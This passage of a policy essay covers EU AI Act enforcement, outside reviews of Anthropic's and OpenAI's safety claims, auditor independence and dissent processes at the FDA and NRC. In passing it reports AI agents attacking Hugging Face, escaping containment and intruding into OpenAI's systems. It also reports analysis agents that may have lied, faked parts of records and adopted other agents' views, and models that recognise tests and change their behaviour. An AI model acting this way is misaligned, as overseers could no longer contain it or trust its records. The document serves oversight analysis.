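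The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules for evaluations and fines. It allows the Commission to demand a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and any access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may also have to switch off its logs so that it cannot see what the examiners are trying. With this much access, a neutral examiner could overcome much of a developer's advantage in finding evidence.

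When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing that the expert is not independent or not qualified. Nobody else has an equivalent right, so a consumer group that thinks an expert is too close to the industry can object only informally.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in EU competition cases. The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. Its own staff get the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted,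 apart from internal documents, if they agree not to share it. This lets the Commission use evidence from a competitor without revealing the competitor's secrets to the provider, but the engineers best able to rebut that evidence may never see all of it.

The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings if the matter is urgent and a breach seems likely at first sight. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The trade group CCIA Europe (2026) objected that the draft rules exceeded the Act and gave providers no right to be heard before the Commission ordered such measures, but the Commission kept the power to order them.

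CCIA Europe's first objection is serious, because implementing rules cannot create powers that the Act does not confer. The second is weaker. Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. An authority under that regulation normally gives a company ten working days to comment, but in an emergency it may act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. That order is reasonable when a model might help someone carry out an attack.

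The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €300 million. The fixed sum is higher for providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory owe 30 per cent of it, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission must also show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

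The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If a breach continues, that period starts only when the breach ends, so a provider could not avoid a fine by showing that the breach began long ago, as OpenAI did to defeat Musk's claim. Each formal step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, and time in court does not count.

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, where the General Court hears such cases first. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk. They have less power over an order to restrict or withdraw a model, which they can annul only if it is unlawful. An appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. To keep selling a model in the meantime, a provider would have to persuade the court that it has a serious case and that waiting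 would cause irreparable harm. EU judges seldom accept lost revenue as irreparable.

### Why outsiders can rarely sue the Commission

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company challenge any decision the Commission addresses to it. Anyone else must show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. A decision concerns people directly if it changes their legal position and leaves those who apply it no choice about how to do so.

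Individual concern is harder to prove. In Plaumann v Commission (1963), a German fruit importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its customs duty on clementines. The Court of Justice held that the importer had to show a characteristic or circumstance that set it apart from everyone else. The importer failed because any business could import clementines.

As a result, a harm that many people share may give none of them standing. In 1998 the Court applied the test to Greenpeace and a group of Canary Islanders who opposed EU funding for two local power stations. Living near the sites did not distinguish the islanders from their neighbours, so the Court refused to hear their case. The nurse who lives near xAI's turbines in Mississippi would probably have lost for the same reason.

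Francis Jacobs, an Advocate General who advised the Court, argued in 2002 that it should not be harder to sue over a measure because it harms more people. He proposed letting people sue if a measure had a substantial adverse effect on their interests. The Court rejected his proposal, saying that any such reform was up to the member states. They relaxed the rule in 2009 for some general regulations, but not for decisions addressed to a single company.

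The Court of Justice defends its strict test by saying that people can go to national courts instead. There, a person can challenge a national authority's decision, and the national judge can ask the Court whether the EU act behind it is valid. This route works poorly for AI models because the Commission enforces the model rules itself, so there is usually no national decision to challenge.

Suing the Commission for failing to act is no easier. Under Article 265 of the treaty, a person must first ask the Commission to act and then wait two months. The Commission can generally end the dispute by stating its position, even if that position is a refusal. The person must also show that the missing decision would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" investigate, so a court would be unlikely to find that it had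 a duty to do so.

Complainants have stronger rights under EU competition law than under the AI Act. A business with a legitimate interest can require the Commission either to pursue its complaint or to reject it formally with reasons, and it can challenge a rejection in court. The AI Act doesn't expressly give downstream AI providers similar rights. They might argue that their right to complain under Article 89 implies them, but no court has decided the point.

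Environmental groups have a stronger right under the EU's Aarhus Regulation of 2006. A non-profit group qualifies if it is independent, has existed for more than two years and has environmental protection as its main aim. It can ask an EU institution to review whether the institution's own decision, or failure to make one, breached environmental law. The request must normally arrive within eight weeks. The institution then has 16 weeks, or 22 at most, to reply with reasons, and the group can challenge the reply in court without passing the Plaumann test.

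Since 2023, other members of the public have also been able to request a review if a breach directly affects their rights, or if at least 4,000 people from five member states support the request, with at least 250 from each.

A similar right for AI would let a digital rights group demand reasons when the Commission closes a case against a developer. It would not let the group block a model, and the eligibility conditions would exclude most competitors that only wanted to cause delay. But 16 weeks is a long time in AI, and the institution that made the decision would also conduct the first review.

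For now, outsiders have to rely on less direct methods. They can ask a national authority to request that the Commission use its powers over model providers, as the AI Act allows. They can complain to the European Ombudsman about maladministration, though the Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission. The EU directive on representative actions also covers the Act, so approved consumer organisations can sue companies in national courts over breaches that harm consumers collectively. This may be the most promising route because it does not depend on the Commission, but a consumer group would still have to link a poor risk assessment to consumer harm.

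### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives this date. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* said the same day that they had gone out that week. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, published the following weekend.

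In some requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

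On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Its members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model escaped containment, state whether it affected the EU and explain what they had changed since. The panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed its future work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The panel has so far influenced the investigation by advising the AI Office, and nobody seems to have reported a qualified alert by early December.

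Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's approach to October. Both dates could be right, since KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports two requests to each company and replies on 24 November. Virkkunen also told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. Journalists and victims had therefore given the regulator information that had not reached it through its own reporting system, although few of them could have filed a formal complaint.

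The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company by 6 December. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected it to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

Any case would have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts doubted in October whether the Act covered these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

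The official's distinction makes practical sense, but the Act does not state it explicitly. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the Commission fined OpenAI on this basis, OpenAI could ask the Court to reject the argument, but probably nobody would have standing to challenge a decision to accept the narrower reading and drop the case.

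### Constructive dialogue or early penalties

The AI Office prefers to begin with private talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. An official also promised providers a "constructive dialogue" in an interview for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

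This approach has practical advantages. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A long dispute with one developer could occupy many of them, and the office depends on developers to explain systems that few outsiders understand. Companies may also be less candid about a near miss if they expect every admission to lead to a fine.

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depended on imposing penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She accepted that the AI Office was short of staff and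 said it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

The record before August supports the letter. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official said in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. Some of the companies that received copyright requests in August had not answered informal ones. Dialogue without a credible penalty did not work well with these companies, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted.

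That is a reason for the Commission to escalate quickly when a company withholds information, but not to fine a provider as an example while the law on testing is unsettled. If the Court annulled the Commission's first fine, other providers would have less reason to fear the next. The Commission also has a political reason for caution. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

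Even with early fines, private dialogue between the AI Office and a developer would still lack the informed third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. The Commission has not named all the companies that received its August requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer received no request because it had cooperated well or because the AI Office trusted it too much.

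## Outside reviewers of developers' safety claims

Developers have voluntarily arranged a few reviews that include informed outsiders, who are missing from the AI Office's private dialogues. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has examined several of Anthropic's risk reports. It also helped investigate OpenAI's agents after their attack on Hugging Face. Both companies showed the reviewers non-public material and kept some control over what the reviewers published.

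### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that later contribute to a disaster. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence on a newer model generally clear but called for more analysis in places.

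METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating scientific research, including AI research, and so was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way.

Anthropic decided to share its evidence with METR, which signed a confidentiality agreement. No outside body appointed METR. But METR did not depend on Anthropic for income. METR says that it runs mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does make significant free use of the companies' models.

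METR saw an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, and the questions in a staff survey. Its March review had also given it answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report.

Anthropic's employee survey mattered most, because Opus 4.6 already did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to reveal much. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic questioned those five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

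METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also objected that the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which grouped employees who put the chance at 1 per cent with those who put it at 49. Questioning only the employees who gave worrying answers could bias the results towards reassurance, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. Its most basic criticism was that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose the overall direction.

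METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Most of the evidence from public use exists only after a release, so a reviewer judging the risk beforehand would have depended much more on the survey. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the report.

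METR raised nine issues, five of which it called significant. It expected Anthropic to fix two of the nine by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. The other seven remained, including every criticism of the survey's design, and Anthropic was not obliged to answer them. METR (2026) published its review both with and without the two corrected issues and recommended the original version, which included them, so readers could still see what Anthropic had got wrong.

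Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication, but it did neither. A veto would have been embarrassing because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR is right to want future agreements to drop the veto, because a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may soften a finding without being asked.

The review took about nine weeks from METR's official start to publication. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

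### The report that OpenAI commissioned

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the work at length, which makes them unusually clear.

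The investigation covered seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, though the answer could shift some blame from OpenAI to the test's designers. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. California's attorney general later sued partly over those safeguards.

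The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts they pointed out the gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

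The extra transcripts led the reviewers to revise their report substantially. This is good evidence that reviewers should be able to dispute whether a company has shown them everything, but these reviewers got the transcripts only because OpenAI chose to cooperate.

The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the work. It limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. The reviewers changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

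The reviewers also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission shows that dependence on access can influence reviewers even when they take no money.

The reviewers did not see OpenAI's own account before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their work was therefore independent fact-finding, and less adversarial than METR's review of Anthropic, in which METR tested a particular argument and found it inadequate.

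### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The best evidence on this kind of dependence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned 473 factories to the existing audit system or a new one. In the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

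Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories they audited also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

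The experiment made all these changes at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. It would also be harder to repeat with AI safety claims. A technician can measure a chimney again, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a survey of 16 employees rules out a danger. Some of a developer's work is easier to check, because a second team could rerun a random sample of its safety tests and compare the results.

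Money can influence auditors in less direct ways too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that assessors may own shares in a developer or later take a job there. It cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. METR avoids the most obvious of these conflicts by refusing developers' money, but donations may not be enough to pay for continuous audits of every frontier developer.

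### Auditors, licensed verifiers and insurers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of auditors who would check developers' safety claims and compare developers' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Four "AI Assurance Levels" would show readers how much an audit can establish.

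| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company provides | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at the organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and a fuller range of systems and processes | No |
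| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The levels would stop a company from presenting a brief test as proof that everything is safe. Under AAL-1, for example, an auditor might confirm that a safeguard blocked most of a set of dangerous requests, but could not rule out that the company had withheld a worse result. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit's conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, which would help with models that change every few weeks.

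To protect auditors' independence, the proposal recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. It does not resolve how to pay for audits without making auditors depend on their clients. Some of its many authors work for organisations, including METR, that could carry out such audits.

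The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes that governments license private regulators. *Regulatory Markets*, which she wrote with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is the main statement of the idea. Governments would set safety outcomes, and developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm that works out how to achieve them. The firms would compete to find better methods, and governments would hold them accountable for the results. Hadfield and a co-author argue in Fortune (2026) that this would also move expertise out of the developers, where most of it is now.

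Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has proposed a voluntary version. A developer could submit to a private overseer and meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, the developer could not be sued by people harmed by a user's misuse of its model. This protection would give developers a strong incentive to join, but the public would lose one way to challenge them and would depend more on the overseer's judgment.

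American legislators have taken up several versions of this model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require each very large frontier developer to retain a licensed verifier to continually assess how it manages catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The House received the bill on 23 July and sent it to committee, where it was still pending, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

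*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under these schemes, as in Gujarat's old system. The pressure to be lenient could be worse in AI because there are so few customers. A verifier that earned its income equally from two frontier developers would lose half of it if one left for a more lenient competitor.

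A government could revoke the licence of a verifier that missed serious problems, but it would first have to notice them. That could be hard, since supporters of private verification assume that governments understand these systems less well than developers do. Random checks like those in Gujarat would help, because a small team of officials could re-examine a sample of each verifier's work.

The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. A verifier that underestimated a danger would lose only its reputation, and perhaps its licence, whereas an insurer would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would have reason to inspect developers carefully and charge the riskier ones more.

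Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the insurer's liability is capped at $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A safeguard that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, but save the insurer only $500,000. American nuclear law has capped liability in this way since 1957. It requires reactor owners to carry liability insurance but limits their total liability, partly because insurers would not accept the full risk.

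Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the government the central role. Under ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), federal examiners would test models and inspect safety practices from the start. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when developers hire their own verifiers, but it requires many more expert officials than governments now employ.

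An internal audit team has easier access to a company's staff and records than outside reviewers do, but it is less independent because it works for the company. Jonas Schuett argued for such a team in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). It would report to the board, not to the executives whose work it examines, and would tell the directors whether the company's risk controls work. The team could find problems that an outside reviewer would miss, but its findings would normally stay inside the company, so outsiders could not use them to challenge the board's decisions.

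The EU has tried to create demand for qualified outside evaluators. Its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits developers to have independent experts evaluate models that pose systemic risk. A developer is excused if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The second exception reflects a real shortage. METR, for example, advises the EU's AI Office under contract and also reviews the companies that the office supervises. But a developer could exploit this exception by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse. The developer also chooses the evaluator, unless the Commission uses its separate power to appoint experts.

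The auditors due by 31 December under the White House accord will have even fewer guaranteed powers. They are to check each company's controls, but the accord sets no common testing method and no government body appoints them, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They report to a committee of the company's board. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor hired in December may at first have few standards to audit against.

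| Design | Who selects the reviewer | Who acts on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic |
| White House accord | The developer | A committee of its board |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer and federal overseers |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, from willing insurers | The insurer, through its prices and conditions |
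| ARI's framework | The government | The government |
| Experts appointed under the EU AI Act | The European Commission | The European Commission |

### Whether disclosure can still restore oversight

All these designs assume that a reviewer who sees enough can judge whether a model is safe. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this becomes less true as models outstrip the people overseeing them. He describes six obstacles to oversight:

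- trade secrets
- more material than anyone can review
- technical standards that hide political choices
- the lack of any physical measure of what a model can do
- models that recognise a test and change their behaviour
- companies that write their own standards and judge their own compliance

Rost thinks disclosure solves the first problem, partly solves the next two and does not solve the last three. He rated six oversight arrangements on six measures, including whether affected people can challenge decisions. He found frontier developers' voluntary commitments strained or failing on all six measures, the UK's AI Security Institute on four, and American regulation of medical devices that use AI on one.

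These ratings are weak evidence for his argument, as he largely acknowledges. He made them alone, and the most capable models in his sample also have the weakest institutions overseeing them, so either capability or weak oversight could explain the pattern. A government could also stop companies from judging themselves by appointing someone else to do it, however capable the models are.

METR's review of Anthropic partly counts against Rost's theory. He says that a case in which disclosure was enough to restore oversight of highly capable AI would undermine it. METR found the missing survey answer because Anthropic disclosed more about the survey, and METR did not need special insight into the model to see that "below 50 per cent" is not the same as "very unlikely". But METR was checking Anthropic's argument about the model, which is easier than checking the model itself.

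The Hugging Face investigation supports Rost more strongly. Many of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the reviewers had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. These agents made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of these agents had lied. They also estimated that agents had faked parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the examples they found were small and easy to spot.

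The reviewers could have reduced this problem, for instance by using an unrelated model as a second reader. An openly available model could have run on OpenAI's own computers without exposing the company's secrets to a competitor. A second reader would not guarantee a correct account, but two unrelated models are less likely to make the same mistake or to cover for the same agent.

Models that recognise tests are a more serious difficulty, which grows as they recognise more of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tests it does not recognise and never in those it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in 1 per cent of all tests, and a reviewer who runs 1,000 will see about ten cases. If it recognises 99 per cent, the reviewer will see an average of half a case per 1,000 tests and will have about a 61 per cent chance of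 seeing none, so publishing the results in full would falsely reassure people.

Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use would help, because ordinary use gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Experiments that make tests harder to recognise would also help. Rost is therefore right that disclosure alone is becoming inadequate, but reviewers who can run their own experiments are not yet limited in the same way. He also notes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a model works. If nobody can verify a safety claim, the regulator could treat that as a reason to restrict the model.

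### What would make the reviews adversarial

Someone other than the developer should choose the reviewer. A public body could assign one at random from a list of qualified groups and pay it from a levy on all developers, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Random assignment would achieve little while only two or three groups can do the work, so the levy might first have to pay for training more groups. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its management, is already a partial alternative because it can request an external review of the company's risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

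The reviewer also needs a duty to look for faults. METR's task was to assess whether Anthropic's argument was sound, and it did find faults, but nobody had the job of making the strongest case that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. A second team could do that, and economists' arguments for using opposed advocates support having one. Paying this team for each fault it reports would encourage trivial complaints, so a fixed fee with random checks on the quality of its work seems safer.

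That team would need more access than either company gave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they could also retrain a model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Retraining a large model could be very expensive, so it makes sense only for serious incidents.

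A company should be able to request redactions to protect sensitive details, but not to veto a review or negotiate its tone. If the company and the reviewer disagree about a redaction, an independent referee could decide within a fixed time. In the meantime, the reviewer could say that it disagrees with the company's conclusion.

Finally, somebody with power over the model has to answer the criticisms. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the OpenAI report on the forum LessWrong, asked for the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The NTSB cannot order changes, but the Department of Transportation must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any it refuses. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to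 improve its survey or explain why the seven remaining criticisms did not matter. A regulator could then judge whether the explanation was adequate. The deadline could be much shorter if the model was about to go on sale.

Developers would have less reason to volunteer for reviews on these terms, so most reviews would have to be compulsory. Reviewers also need some protection. The FTC's investigation covers METR too, and Stan lists the agency's chairman as a vice chair of the task force implementing the White House accord. The agency may have good reasons to want METR's records, but a small non-profit that could face large legal bills may hesitate to examine the next incident.

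## Dissent inside oversight bodies

An overseer's own staff and advisers often see evidence that outside reviewers have to ask for. They can object if they think its leaders are making a mistake, and some institutions give them a formal way to do so. At the FDA, the American drug regulator, scientists from different disciplines review each new drug, and committees of outside experts vote on difficult cases. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although its statistical reviewers and nearly all of its advisers opposed approval.

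### The approval of aducanumab

Aducanumab clears beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Its manufacturer, Biogen, ran two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 because neither looked likely to succeed. Biogen then analysed three more months of data. Patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22 per cent less than those on a placebo, but ENGAGE had still failed.

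The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE exceptionally persuasive and gave little weight to ENGAGE, while its statistical reviewers considered the evidence too weak. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* mostly sides with the clinical reviewers and argues that the statistical reviewers drew several wrong inferences, but it also criticises the clinical review for dismissing ENGAGE too easily. Separate reviews are of limited use to an agency if nobody makes each team respond to the other's arguments, and the statistical team seems to have worked in isolation. Its review is still marked as a draft.

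In November 2020 ten of the 11 members of the FDA's advisory committee voted against aducanumab and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. They were worried about swelling in patients' brains and the conflicting trials. The FDA nevertheless approved the drug on 7 June 2021 on a different ground, using accelerated approval, which relies on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that officials expect to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate was the reduction in amyloid, and the FDA had not asked the committee whether that was good enough, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*. The FDA gave Biogen, the drug's maker, up to nine years to confirm that it helped patients.

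Three committee members resigned, some complaining that the process "made a mockery" of the committee's role. The resignations attracted publicity but also removed three sceptics from the committee. The FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked for an independent investigation of its officials' contacts with Biogen. European and Japanese regulators refused to approve the drug that December.

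The dispute continued when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had to decide whether to pay for aducanumab. About one in ten of the distinct comments it received were about the FDA's decision, some praising it and others condemning it, according to *A review of public comments*. Medicare limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. But two later drugs that clear amyloid modestly slowed the disease in large trials. Those results support the FDA's decision to rely on amyloid more than they support its interpretation of Biogen's two trials.

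The FDA usually follows the advice of its advisory committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's eventual decision differed from the committee's advice after 25 of the 207 votes on a drug's first approval (12 per cent), and in 20 of those cases it approved a drug that the committee had voted against. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covered 88 meetings and found that the FDA had followed 85 per cent of recommendations.

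Many of these departures were probably less defiant than the approval of aducanumab. Drugs approved after a negative vote waited a median of 700 days, long enough for a company to produce new evidence, whereas aducanumab waited seven months. However, the FDA usually did not reconvene its advisers before approving a drug they had rejected, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. It also consulted committees less often over time, which can reduce how often an agency overrules its advisers.

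### How nuclear regulators handle staff dissent

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, must answer employees who dissent. Any employee who disagrees with an established NRC position can file a "differing professional opinion", and a separate procedure covers decisions still in draft. The NRC's (2023) rules set a time goal for each step.

| Step | What happens | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
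| Screening | A programme manager checks that the objection is eligible | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The manager looks for an informal settlement | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | The panel normally has three members, one of them from the dissenter's list | 10 |
| Panel review | The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the dissenter, investigates and reports | 75 |
| Decision | A senior manager accepts or rejects the objection and gives reasons | 30 |
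| Appeal | The agency's top manager, or in some cases the commissioners, decide again | 77 |

Under the NRC's Differing Views Program, the dissenter can prepare the case in working hours, and a manager can file it for someone who wants to stay unnamed. The panel's chair normally comes from a different office and cannot be the dissenter's direct supervisor. These are good protections, but the panel's report does not bind the senior manager, who usually runs the office that took the disputed position. The dissenter also has to carry out the final decision. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC revised the programme in March 2026 to make it much quicker.

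Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) filed 28 differing professional opinions in the decade after 2004, and the agency decided 24 of them. The NRC (2014) did not report how many dissenters won. It surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine felt that management had heard them, and seven thought the process had improved the decision. But the survey missed anyone who had quit because of how the agency treated them.

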